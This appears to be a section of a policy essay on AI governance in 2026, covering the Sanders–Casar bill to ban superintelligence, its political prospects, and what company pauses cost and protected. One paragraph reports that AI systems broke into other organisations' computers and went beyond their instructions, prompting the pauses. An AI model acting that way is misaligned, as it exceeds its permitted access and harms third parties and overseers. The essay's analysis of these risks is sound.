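The federal government has shown that it can stop a release, but it mostly opposes general limits. In June 2026, it used export controls to stop the spread of Anthropic's Fable model because of cybersecurity concerns, according to Fakti.bg. Trump told the United Nations in September, "We will only encourage superintelligence", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*.

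### The bill to ban superintelligence

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, is the only one of these measures aimed at the companies' goal itself. It would ban any AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", or that could destroy or disempower humanity, including by overthrowing the federal government. According to MeriTalk, a summary of the bill also covers systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks. That wording would ban AGI as Google DeepMind defines it.

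The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and the government could dissolve companies that did. Sanders and Casar also try to address foreign competition by directing the government to seek international agreements and use export controls against development elsewhere. The success of these measures would depend mainly on China. Without its agreement, the United States might be in the same position as the supervised fund.

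Some employees of AI companies support the bill. One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, said the most likely outcome of the present course is "an existential catastrophe for humanity" (Los Angeles Times, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, 2026).

Sanders and Casar introduced the bill in a Republican Congress, where it had little chance. That Congress ends in early January 2027, so they will have to introduce it again. After the midterms, Sanders urged the new Democratic majority to pass a ban, Common Dreams reported. Democrats would still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto the bill, which would then need two-thirds votes in both chambers to become law. More modest rules have a better chance, but in September a bipartisan group of ten House members still had to ask their own leaders for faster action on existing oversight bills, according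 to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

### What restraint has cost and what it has protected

No AI company visibly lost its position by holding back in 2026. At the end of September, Axios reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion, up from a reported figure of more than $40 billion in mid-August. Such a large jump makes the figures doubtful, but nothing suggests that customers were leaving. By late September, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra on the research firm Artificial Analysis's index of model performance. Anthropic had also paused some of its training, so OpenAI's restraint can't easily explain Anthropic's lead.

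This is a weak test, because the two leading companies held back in the same few weeks. It doesn't show what happens to a company that stops for a year while its rivals continue. The harm from shelving GPT-6.1 Astra may also take longer to appear. Anthropic's change of policy in February suggests that it expected a long pause to be very damaging if it paused alone.

The restraint also did much more to protect safety than to protect people's influence. The companies paused because their systems had broken into other organisations' computers or gone beyond their instructions, not because a model might replace too many workers, make its owners too powerful or leave a government less dependent on its citizens. The accord's deadlines concern model safety, and the special duty of OpenAI's directors covers safety and security.

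Safety matters because people would lose all their influence if AI systems permanently escaped human control. But making AI systems safer could also speed up a different loss of influence, in which people hand over their work and decisions to machines that obey them. For example, once an outside auditor has confirmed that a hospital's AI system is reliable, the hospital has one less reason to keep its doctors in charge. A slowdown would give people more time to respond to both dangers, but it would help only if it lasted much longer than a few weeks.

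The Sanders–Casar bill would do more to keep people necessary, because it would stop companies from building one system that is better than people at most things. But it would still allow narrower systems that are each superhuman in one field, and several of these could together replace a large part of the workforce.

Voters and employees used their influence more directly. Communities that refused data centres withheld land and permits that AI companies need. People can do this even if nobody needs their labour, although a company can look for another site. Employees' labour is harder to replace, and OpenAI has to listen to its researchers for as long as it can't automate their work. After the campaign against Bores, Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future amid protests from OpenAI's staff, NDTV Profit reported.
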